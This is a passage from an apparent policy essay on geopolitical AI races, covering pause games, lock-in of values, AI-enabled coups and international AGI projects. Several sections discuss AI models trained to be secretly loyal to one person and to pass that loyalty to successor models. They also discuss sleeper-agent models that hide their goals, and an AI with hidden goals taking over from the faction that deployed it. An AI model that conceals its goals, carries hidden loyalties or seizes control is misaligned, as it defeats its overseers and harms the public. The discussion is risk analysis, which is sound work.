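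Safety knowledge can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* describes pacts in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can enforce itself if both sides prefer it to a race, but when the prize is large, it works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard. This kind of pact resembles the American offer of bombs that Britain refused in 1949. An AI pact would lower the risk of accidents by removing a developer, but leave the ally dependent on American promises.

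### When a state would rather pause

In the models so far, a rival's victory is never worse than a disaster, but it is about as bad when enmity is at its highest. If a disaster means human extinction, it could be far worse than even the most complete defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Edward Roussel and colleagues (May 2026), allows for this in a game between two states that each choose to race or pause. The outcome depends on four variables:

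- **The capability gap, Δ,** is how far the leader is ahead.
- **The winner's advantage, W,** runs from 0 to 1 and plays the same part as enmity. A state values a rival's safe victory at 1 − W.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C,** is how bad a disaster is, compared with a safe victory worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
- **Technological uncertainty, σ,** is how much luck decides the race, so a low σ corresponds to a high m.

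Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses is completely safe, while a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. The 15 per cent is a judgment based on surveys of AI researchers, which did not ask how much danger racing adds. In one large survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters as bad as extinction. In an earlier one, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. Median estimates for extinction alone are often around 5 per cent.

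The table gives one state's expected payoffs when the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), σ is 0.1, and a disaster is three times as bad as a safe victory is good (C = 3).

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.500 | −0.185 |
| State races | 0.327 | −0.025 |

Each state does better to pause if its rival pauses and to race if its rival races. A state that pauses alone has only an 18 per cent chance of winning and still suffers if the rival causes a catastrophe. Both states do best if both pause, and neither then has a reason to break the pause, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too.

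The formulas in the paper's appendix show how bad a disaster must be for a state to pause. Between equals, with W and σ as before, a state pauses alongside a pausing rival if C is above 1.6. It pauses even while the rival races if C is above 8.9. If one state is 0.2 ahead, it will join a mutual pause whatever C is, and will pause alone if C is above 1.35. The laggard joins it only if C is above 3.56. Depending on these thresholds, the states find themselves in one of four "worlds":

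| Cost of a disaster (C) | Equal states | One state 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption: both race | Preemption: both race |
| 2 | Trust: both pause or both race | Subversion: the leader pauses and the laggard races |
| 5 | Trust: both pause or both race | Safe Harmony: both pause |
| 10 | Safe Harmony: both pause | Safe Harmony: both pause |

A pact that lengthens the American lead could therefore help or hurt. If both governments think a disaster would be five times as bad as victory is good, a longer lead replaces a fragile pause with a stable one. If they think it would be only twice as bad, a longer lead removes the chance of a mutual pause, because China would keep racing. In either case the United States would still be ahead after pausing, since a pause lowers its performance by 0.15 and it leads by 0.2.

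Pausing is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds between equals drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Anything that prevents the winner from dominating the loser has this effect, including nuclear weapons that still deter. Greater uncertainty has a larger effect on the higher threshold, which falls to 2.2 if σ doubles to 0.2. Roussel and colleagues did not include a third state, but they expect more players to make a stable pause less likely.

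The thresholds are quite sensitive to the assumed 15 per cent. In the model, this number is also the speed a state gains by racing, so a less dangerous race also gains a state less speed. At 5 per cent, the thresholds for two equal states become 2.9 and 5.2, which makes a mutual pause harder to start but a lone pause easier to justify. A pause in the model is also milder than a ban on superintelligence, because one of the two states still eventually wins, but safely. A government that expects to lose the safe race would have to accept losing.

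Governments' beliefs about C matter more than its true value. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that governments take the danger seriously enough to pay for tests, but not that any of them thinks a disaster would be several times worse than losing to its main rival.

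### Whether several AIs would check each other

A second lab with frontier experience could repeat the leader's experiments and notice flaws in its safety claims. Race models leave this out because they treat other developers only as a source of pressure. A government with its own lab could also study advanced models without Washington's permission, which Britain's testers needed in September 2026. It would be studying its own models, but labs that use similar methods probably share many problems.

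Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a more ambitious argument in *The Polarity Problem*. They suppose that each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values. If one defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about 10 per cent of them will be on humanity's side, and people might keep some influence as part of a coalition, much as small states do in international politics.

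The argument works only if a minority of friendly AIs can protect people from the rest. If five AIs each have an independent 90 per cent chance of being safe, and one safe AI is enough to contain the others, humanity is almost certain to survive. But if one unsafe AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of survival is only 59 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a single AI. Engineered pathogens are a reason to fear the second case, because releasing one may be much easier than protecting everyone from it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer several AIs, but they accept that people could become civilian casualties in a long conflict between AIs, and say that several are safer only if such conflicts are rare.

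The labs' chances of an accident are unlikely to be independent either. A new lab that hired its researchers from American companies, started from their published methods and used their coding agents might well reproduce their mistakes, and more labs with the same flaw would offer no protection against it. A lab that took a different technical approach would be a better check, but it would be less likely to reach the frontier.

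Even a safe second AI has to survive long enough to be useful. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model, the first AI eliminates the second if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second's lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. If the lag averages 60 days and it takes about 6 days to prepare an attack and 3 to prepare a defence, the first AI almost certainly ends up alone. If the lag averages 15 days and an attack takes about 30 days to prepare, the chance that the first AI ends up alone is 0.3 per cent. With a lag of six months, the second AI would survive only if an attack took longer than six months to prepare or the first AI chose not to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the first AI to be more likely to choose not to attack when there are many AIs and none can be sure that it is the first.

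A lab must therefore be close behind the leader to check its power, but the race models suggest that a close rival is often the most dangerous kind. A lab can avoid this trade-off only if it is both close and friendly, with governments that would rather see a safe American AI than take a serious risk to get their own first. This is a reason to combine building a lab with joining a security pact, as Britain did with nuclear weapons.

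### Whether competition has already changed what labs do

Two leading American companies have made their safety commitments depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and ensure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The Decoder cited reports from around the same time that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4.

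Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its policy and dropped a pledge to stop training any model that reached a dangerous level of capability unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the revision the policy's most significant update yet.

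Anthropic's reasoning closely follows the race models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up its pledge before any rival had forced it to choose, expecting to need the freedom later.

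Companies have a reason to blame competitors for decisions that are also profitable, and a weaker written promise doesn't prove that a company's models have become more dangerous. The new policy also added some safeguards. Anthropic now has to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and it aims to have independent experts review those reports. Competition has changed what these two companies are willing to promise, but its effect on the number of accidents is unknown.

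Anthropic has retained some conditional commitments, including one to follow its stricter recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This is sensible in the Trust world, where each side pauses if it believes the other will. But every new frontier lab gives the others one more developer to verify. If each rival independently had a 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all of them complied would be 73 per cent with three rivals and 66 per cent with four. A public lab could improve those odds by opening itself to inspection from the start, if the governments funding it cared more about safety than about catching up.

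## Value lock-in under one dominant actor

A country that won the AI race without causing an accident could still do lasting harm, because it might be able to make its rule permanent. No empire has managed that. Rulers died and their heirs wanted other things, soldiers and officials stopped obeying, or foreign rivals invaded. Advanced AI could remove all these limits, so other countries could no longer count on a bad government to fall eventually.

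### How rule could become permanent

The best-known account of the mechanism is *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022). It defines global value lock-in as a shift from a situation where powerful actors might come to hold many different values to one where they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any others. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adds that lock-in requires only that the people in power never change course, even if they could.

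A dominant power that wanted to enforce a constitution indefinitely could do it in four steps, which Forethought summarises from the earlier paper:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It lets this AI run the country, or builds all military and police AIs to obey the constitution and to consult the AI when the meaning is unclear.
3. It stores copies of the AI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
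4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the working AIs, which change as they learn, still have the same goals.

The last step solves the problem of succession. American judges have to work out what the framers of the US Constitution meant, but this regime could ask the original AI. Keeping copies costs little and makes losing the AI very unlikely. With five copies, each having an independent 1 per cent chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing all five in the same year would be one in ten billion.

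Value lock-in depends on three demanding conditions. Developers must be able to give an AI exact goals, which they can't do reliably today. AI must be able to replace the soldiers, police and officials who might otherwise refuse orders, and no outside power can be strong enough to interfere. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that a regime would find it much easier to ensure permanent loyalty from AIs than from human supporters. It also suggests that a world government's constitution could last for an extremely long time because there would be no competing states.

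A regime would not need all this at the start. Forethought imagines a world government that is secure for only ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure the next forty. Suppose a regime has a 5 per cent chance of falling in its first period. If that risk stays the same in every period, the regime has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a hundred periods. If the risk halves each period, it has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever.

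The fall of past empires is weak evidence against this argument, because none of them could reduce their risk of falling in this way. But there is also no direct evidence that an AI-based regime could keep reducing its own risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) fairly objects that concentrated power is not by itself permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available ways of correcting abuses would fail. Finnveden and colleagues' mechanism is part of the explanation, since a court ruling or a lost election removes a ruler only if somebody enforces it.

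A weaker kind of lock-in could happen without any seizure of power. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a population and its AI that shape each other's values. If developers also write their own values into the AI, those values constantly pull subcultures towards the centre, even when people have little influence on each other. This is a mathematical result, and nobody has measured the effect in a real society. The effect would matter to countries in a security pact because their schools and ministries would be using AI whose values an American company had chosen.

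### Rule by a state, a faction or an AI

The dominant actor could be a state, a small group that has seized the state, or an AI that nobody controls. A middle power that joins the United States because it trusts American democracy is considering only the first case. Voters could still change that government's policy, and a treaty might restrain it, but a faction that had ignored its country's constitution would be unlikely to respect a treaty.

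Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how a faction could take over. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Even dictators need people to fight, govern and work for them. AI that surpassed the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking could remove this need.

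A head of state could demand that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and the army might deploy them in a crisis before anyone had settled how they should respond to an illegal order. The head of an AI company could use AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to one person. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, some of which would eventually control an army's drones. A few executives or officials could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to hack military systems or build weapons in secret. The plotters might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when no one else intervened.

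Researchers have already trained AI "sleeper agents" that hide their goals until they can act on them, although Forethought says today's versions are basic and easy to detect. *Here Are The Pathways* finds the threat convincing but notes that it was recently formulated and has little empirical research behind it. Exclusive access is easier to imagine because it could start as a safety measure. If Anthropic or OpenAI kept its best models internal because they were too dangerous to release, a few people would have capabilities that nobody else could match.

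A coup in the leading country could give the coup's leaders control of the rest of the world, so an ally that signs a pact with a democracy might end up under a dictator. Forethought expects such a dictator to be worse than the average person, because people who seek absolute power are more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic.

Rule by a faction could also turn into rule by AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. If the AI had hidden goals, it could then take over from the plotters and preserve those goals with the same copies and checks that a human regime would use.

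Forethought recommends that developers have outsiders audit their models for secret loyalties, that armies buy AI from several independent projects, and that no one person command enough military AI to stage a coup. It also recommends spreading power over AI across countries, either through agreements like the Quebec Agreement or by supporting frontier AI development in several countries. These are close to the two options for middle powers. The Quebec Agreement is not an encouraging precedent, however, because within five years Britain had given up its say over the use of the bomb.

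### Whether the West should have a single AGI project

Some AI governance plans would merge the leading American labs into one project, perhaps with allied support. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how such a merger would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security.

A merger would end the race between Western labs, but the gain may be smaller than it seems, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation might slow a race between separate labs. Separate labs also have reasons to outdo each other on safety, for example by scrutinising a rival's models or publishing safety research to look more responsible.

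It is unclear how merging the American labs would affect the race with China. Pooling compute could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But bureaucracy could slow the project down, and China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal American models or blockading Taiwan. If the government had justified the merger as necessary to beat China, pausing would be politically harder, even with a long lead.

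The project would make power more concentrated. No other Western lab would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models, because no competitor could take its customers. It would also work more closely with the government. To limit this concentration, the government could let private companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or forbid the project to lobby politicians. But these rules would be a weaker check than competition, because the government could drop them, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive.

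A merged project could be more secure because it would have fewer systems to protect and more money to spend on protecting them. But it would also be a more attractive target, and a very large project might have more people and buildings to guard than several small ones. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep dangerous models from spreading to weaker actors than to prevent China from stealing them, because China has the resources and would have a stronger motive.

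Forethought's best guess is that centralising is "probably net bad", mainly because of the concentration of power. It stresses that this is very uncertain, and names several ways in which it could be wrong:

- Perhaps only a single project could be made secure enough.
- Regulation might fail to restrain a race between Western labs.
- China might be unable to speed up much, so that a merger would lengthen the American lead.
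- Someone might design a single project with robust protections against a coup.
- The danger from misaligned AI or the spread of deadly technologies might outweigh the danger from concentrated power.

The last possibility deserves the most attention, because Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many others' estimates. A reader who put it at 50 per cent could reasonably accept more concentration of power in return for less racing. But that reader would also need to believe that a merger reduces racing with China, which Forethought doubts.

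Some people support a merger because they consider it inevitable and would rather plan it well now than rush it later. Forethought replies that rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If AI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make money. A government could keep the leader from pulling too far ahead by requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The government could also make the leader sell rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

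For allies, this means it matters who receives their chips. Supplying several competing American companies strengthens the United States without removing the companies' checks on each other, while supplying one government project may help create the kind of power that allies fear. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes internal auditors, a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe independently of the people managing it, and a plan for responding to an internal power grab. These precautions are sensible, but the project's leaders might be the ones grabbing power. Forethought has seen no plan that comes close to explaining what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances.

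### How many people should hold power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates how much the future would lose if only a few people shaped it. Its main model assumes that some moral view is correct and that a future is better in direct proportion to the resources devoted to that view. Powerholders differ from each other as much as randomly chosen people do, and can trade. The model sorts them into three types:

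- "Bodhisattvas" want to use as many resources as possible for what is truly good.
- "Rivals" want equally large resources for something incompatible.
- "Easygoers" want a good life nearby and don't much care what happens in distant galaxies.

After an intelligence explosion, the powerholders bid for resources in space. Easygoers buy the nearby ones, and the bodhisattvas and rivals share the rest, which is nearly everything. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B/(B + R) of its possible value, or almost none if there are no bodhisattvas.

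A larger group of powerholders is therefore more likely to include at least one bodhisattva, but it is also more likely to include a "destroyer", someone willing and able to ruin everything for everyone. The table shows the expected value if one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, first with no destroyers and then with one in 100,000.

| Powerholders | Expected share of possible value, no destroyers | Expected share, with destroyers |
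|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1 million | 50% | About 0% |

The best number of powerholders depends heavily on these rates, which are guesses. Forethought's estimates range from one person in four to one in a million for bodhisattvas, and from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million for destroyers. Averaging over ranges like these, it finds that adding powerholders helps until there are about a million of them without destroyers, or about 10,000 with destroyers. It gives destroyers less weight because it thinks one person probably couldn't ruin everything unless the others failed to take precautions.

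Larger groups have two other advantages. First, they can pool resources for things that everybody values a little. Suppose each person values a unit spent on some shared good at a thousandth of a unit spent on a private goal. If 2,000 people each give up one unit, each loses 1 and gains 2,000 × 0.001 = 2. With only 500 people, each would lose 1 and gain 0.5, so there would be no deal. Second, people may think better about their values when equals disagree with them. A sole dictator may hear only from flatterers and obedient AI, so most of this gain comes from having ten to a hundred powerholders instead of one.

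Forethought estimates that the best number of people to share power is between 10,000 and a million, but it suspects the true figure is higher because the estimate leaves out fairness, the illegitimacy of most power grabs and the bad character of the people likely to attempt them. It also warns that a small group that seized power would probably be much less diverse than the model assumes. Ten officials from one administration, for example, may have little more moral diversity than a single official.

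If American voters really controlled superintelligence, there would already be far more than a million powerholders, and adding German and Japanese voters would hardly improve the result. The main danger in this model is that control shrinks from millions of people to a handful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) makes the same comparison, noting that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens adds eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world adds about one.

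That judgment concerns the value of the whole future, but a middle power also has narrower interests. Germans could be badly off in a world that American voters had made excellent by most moral standards, for example if those voters cared little about German industry or independence.

### The case for a democratic leader

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known argument for an American victory in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could use robot police, mass surveillance and near-perfect lie detection to end all opposition. Past dictatorships fell to coups and revolts, but he argues that obedient machines would make both impossible. He believes someone will have this power, and he wants an alliance of democracies led by the United States to hold it.

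Aschenbrenner also thinks a long lead would make the world safer. With a lead of two months, the United States would rush through the most dangerous stage of development, but with two years it could stop to solve safety problems. Once its victory was certain, it would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of weapons.

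Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are. He bases his case on democracy, which he trusts because it allows experiments and corrects mistakes. This is a good reason to prefer a democratic winner to the Chinese Communist Party, which already practises mass surveillance and punishes dissent. But it supports American dominance only if the United States stays democratic after it wins. A president with robot police could use them as a dictator would, and Aschenbrenner expects the temptation to be terrible.

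Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of beating China and, if it wins, a 5 per cent chance of falling to a coup. If a Chinese victory always means permanent dictatorship, the total risk of dictatorship is 24 per cent. Now suppose that merging the American labs raises the chance of victory to 90 per cent but the chance of a coup to 20 per cent. The total risk rises to 28 per cent. The merger would reduce the risk only if the chance of a coup stayed below about 16 per cent.

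These figures are invented, and the assumption about China favours Aschenbrenner's argument. He concedes that China might leave other countries alone even if it had superintelligence. Still, the example shows that someone can agree with him about the danger from China and reject a plan that weakens checks on the US government. Allies can similarly help the United States win while insisting that several companies, Congress and foreign governments can see what its most powerful AI is doing.

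### What competition could destroy

Dividing power among many states might not preserve what people value. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues for taking such a world more seriously, but lists among its dangers "multipolar traps", in which each actor follows its own interest and everyone ends up worse off.

If two equally large economies could double every year by reinvesting all their output, a country that instead spent a fifth of its output on art, leisure and care for the elderly would grow by 80 per cent a year. After twenty years, its economy would be only 12 per cent as large as that of a rival that reinvested everything. If the larger country can conquer or buy out the smaller one, the survivors will be the countries that gave up everything except growth. Nobody would have chosen this result, and a dominant power could have prevented it.

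The smaller country could survive if defence were much easier than attack, but competition might then stop. Forethought points out that if no country could conquer another, whoever held territory or resources at that moment might keep them forever. The world would have several permanent rulers instead of one, and a dictator among them could still lock in the values of a whole country.

States might also escape the trap by agreeing to limit competition. Forethought describes treaties that AI would enforce. Each country would build its military and police AIs to obey the treaty, and the other would inspect them. This would require much better methods for finding out what an AI is trying to do. With them, countries could stop destructive competition without accepting a single ruler. The danger of competition is therefore a stronger reason to develop ways of making binding agreements than to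 support one country's dominance.

### Whether allies would check the leader or share its rule

Current American pacts give allies no say over how anyone trains or uses AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a pact that would give them a say, modelled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental satellite organisation founded in the 1960s. The pact's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

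The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Decisions about the AI's basic values, its deployment and the release of its parameters would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the nine founders. The United States would therefore need at least five of its eight partners, and any four could block a decision. The partners would have too few votes to give the AI new values without the United States.

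Forethought gives two reasons why such a coalition is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. Each member fears that the others will disempower it, so it insists on checks. And since few democratic leaders want to be dictators, a majority of them is much less likely to want dictatorship than one leader chosen at random.

The argument requires allies that can refuse. Suppose an American president asks for control of the AI and needs at least five of the eight partners to agree. If each partner has an independent 10 per cent chance of agreeing, the president has a 0.04 per cent chance of success. If fear of losing American protection raises each partner's chance of agreeing to 50 per cent, the president's chance rises to 36 per cent. The true risk could be even higher, since the partners would all face the same pressure at once.

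Forethought would back the votes with physical controls. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and every founder's leaders would have switches to shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to consent before anyone could decrypt it. These controls are much stronger than a promise, but the founders would have to decrypt the model to use it, and the United States might then copy it inside one of its own data centres.

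Allies that joined the coalition would also weaken an outside check on the leading state. Forethought notes that other countries could threaten a leading state with war or the loss of chip-making equipment to make it share its AI. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would have little to fear from such threats. Allies would have to rely on their votes and switches within the coalition instead of the leverage they had outside it.

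Countries outside the project would see the allies as partners in American rule. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and countries that refused to stop would lose access to all AI-related trade. Countries that complied would get cheap but restricted access to AI, a share of the equity and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Forethought admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions.

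It defends the exclusion partly with a survey of 24 countries, in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strongman or the army. Among the countries most likely to join, the figure was 31 per cent. These results are a reason to worry about giving every government a vote, but 31 per cent is still a lot of support for strongman or military rule in the countries that would hold the power. Forethought would make the arrangement temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of human-level AI or by 2045, whichever came first. The members would then negotiate those terms from an even stronger position.

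Forethought tentatively prefers this kind of project to an American government project, but is less sure that it would be better than well-regulated private companies. That fits with its earlier doubts about a single Western project. Giving allies votes would make a monopoly safer, but having several independent labs might be even safer.

### Whether a second lab adds a check or another autocrat

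A frontier lab outside the United States, with expertise comparable to that of American labs, could check American models for secret loyalties and give allied armies a second supplier. If one supplier's drones joined a coup, the other's might stop them. The lab would have to be close to the frontier to be useful in this way. Forethought warns that a leader far ahead of its auditors could hide loyalties from them.

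The lab would also need independent tools. If the American coding agents it rented at first were secretly loyal to someone, they could build the same loyalty into its models. Two armies that bought from different suppliers could then both be using models loyal to the same person. The lab could reduce this risk by using agents from several companies and having people review the code, but both precautions would slow its effort to catch up.

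A national lab could also help its own government entrench itself. A prime minister planning a coup would need only AI good enough to replace or defeat the country's own soldiers and police, and a lab too far behind to limit Washington's power might still be able to build it. Refusing to build a lab would not remove the danger, because open-weight or imported models could serve the same purpose. But a lab under the government's direct control would make it easier to train loyal models in secret.

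Shared ownership would help if several governments had to approve the lab's important decisions and outside auditors could inspect its models. A lab that answered to one leader would help much less. It might stop another country's dictator from ruling the world. But in the moral diversity model, going from one independent dictator to two raises the expected share of the future's value only from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent.

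## Stopping the leader instead of joining or matching it

A country that can neither trust the leading AI power nor catch up with it might try to stop it, most drastically by attacking. Such an attack would be a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Suppose a government thinks it would have a 40 per cent chance of staying independent if it attacked a rival's data centres today, but only 20 per cent if it let the rival build superintelligence. It would attack even though it expected to lose. The rival could promise never to abuse its power, but nobody could enforce that promise once it had superintelligence.

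### Why a long lead and a close race are both dangerous

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify an American race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If both are true, China would have to treat an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack before the Americans finished.

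China could stop short of all-out war and use cyberattacks or conventional missiles against data centres and chip factories, gambling that Washington would not risk nuclear war over them. Katzke and Futerman think these options may make an attack more likely because they look less dangerous. They also cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

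They see only three conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war:

- **Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do.** But then they aren't racing, so the United States has no need to race either.
- **It hides how far it has got.** This probably wouldn't work, because other governments can watch the building sites, power use, supply chains and researchers of such a large project.
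- **Its rivals believe they can win.** This requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Security that stops Chinese spies from stealing American models gives China more reason to attack, because it can no longer keep up through theft. Concentrating a project in a few guarded sites also makes it easier to destroy. If allies host American data centres in return for access, as Leicht recommends, those data centres might be targets too.

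A close race prevents war only while both sides prefer their chances in the race to their chances in a war. In the example above, a government that saw a 50 per cent chance of winning the race would wait, because war offers only 40 per cent. If its intelligence service then reported a breakthrough in the rival's lab and the government lowered its estimate to 30 per cent, it would attack, even if the report was false.

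Rendall and colleagues add that racing would speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker state that was losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already breached its systems.

They still doubt that either superpower would attack now, partly because it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme. The danger would grow if one side's AI were clearly improving itself very fast. A government might not need spies to detect this, since METR already publishes estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Taiwan is an obvious flashpoint because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

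### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders, at least in public, neither talk nor act as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying for policies meant to beat China comes from technology companies, which have a commercial interest in them.

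Americans have talked about a race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, and President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Washington has not consistently acted on this view either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

This evidence shows that China has not openly committed itself to a race. It is weaker evidence that China isn't racing, because a racing government would have reasons to hide it, and a shortage of chips would hold China back whatever its intentions. China's draft export controls of October 2026 are also a small step towards the technology controls that Rendall and colleagues find missing. If they are right, though, American preparations to win a race could start one. A pact that used every ally's chips to support American labs would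 be one such preparation.

### Whether one dominant power would keep the peace

Some people might accept a dangerous race if they expected the winner to keep the peace. Political scientists debated a similar question about American power after the Soviet Union collapsed. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the United States was too far ahead for any state to challenge it, so major powers had no reason to fight over leadership and less reason to arm against each other.

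Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that dominance prevents only wars between great powers. The dominant state still fights smaller states that resist it and have no other great power to protect them, and smaller states fight each other when it stays out of their disputes. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War. Middle powers should worry about these kinds of wars, because a country that defied the winner of an AI race would have no rival power to turn to, which is a reason to be on good terms with the likely winner.

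Wohlforth and Monteiro were writing about the United States when it was already dominant. It became dominant because its rival collapsed, whereas an AI leader would have to overtake rivals that were still strong. The Soviet Union didn't start a war with the United States to stop its own decline, which is some evidence that declining powers don't always fight. But the Soviet Union still had nuclear weapons to protect it from invasion if it lost the contest, and a state that expected a superintelligence to disarm it couldn't count on that protection.

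Sarah Kreps argues in her RAND volume with colleagues that faster development of AGI could make relations between states more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her essay for the hope that AGI would reduce misperception and miscalculation. If governments go to war because they misjudge each other's strength, a short period of uncertainty is safer than a long one. But clarity prevents war only if what states learn is reassuring, because a state that is behind and can see its defeat coming may attack.

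### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think the threat of attack could keep the peace.

A state that saw a rival trying to gain sole control of superintelligence would sabotage the project. It might begin by secretly degrading the training of a model and, if that failed, damage the data centres. Since every major power could do this to the others, none would expect an attempt to succeed, so none would make one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the world is already approaching this situation. To keep it stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make those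 centres more transparent to rivals.

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation, which can come after the attack, but sabotage works only if the saboteur notices a rival's bid for dominance in time to stop it. If it has a 70 per cent chance of noticing and its sabotage then has a 70 per cent chance of working, the bid still succeeds 51 per cent of the time. A government that expected success to make it dominant might accept those odds.

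Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to train a superintelligence. The decisive step might also be a better algorithm, which needs no new building. And the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to hide or fortify their projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore recommends early agreements against secrecy, such as a ban on data centres in bunkers or on submarines. If the major powers began tracking all AI chips soon, secret data centres would become much less likely.

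Governments would have to agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but AI improves a little every few weeks. A low red line might forbid what companies already do, such as using AI to speed up AI research, while a high one might leave too little time to stop the leader. If the leader needed three months to get from the red line to a decisive advantage, and its rival took two months to confirm the crossing and choose a response, any sabotage would have to succeed within one month.

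Cyberattacks are the least dangerous kind of sabotage, but they are hard to use as a threat. If China revealed which flaw in an American data centre it planned to exploit, American engineers would repair it. A missile strike is easier to threaten, but a strike on either superpower would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state. A state might also attack by mistake. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that a state mistook ordinary training for a bid for dominance and attacked, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 40 per cent.

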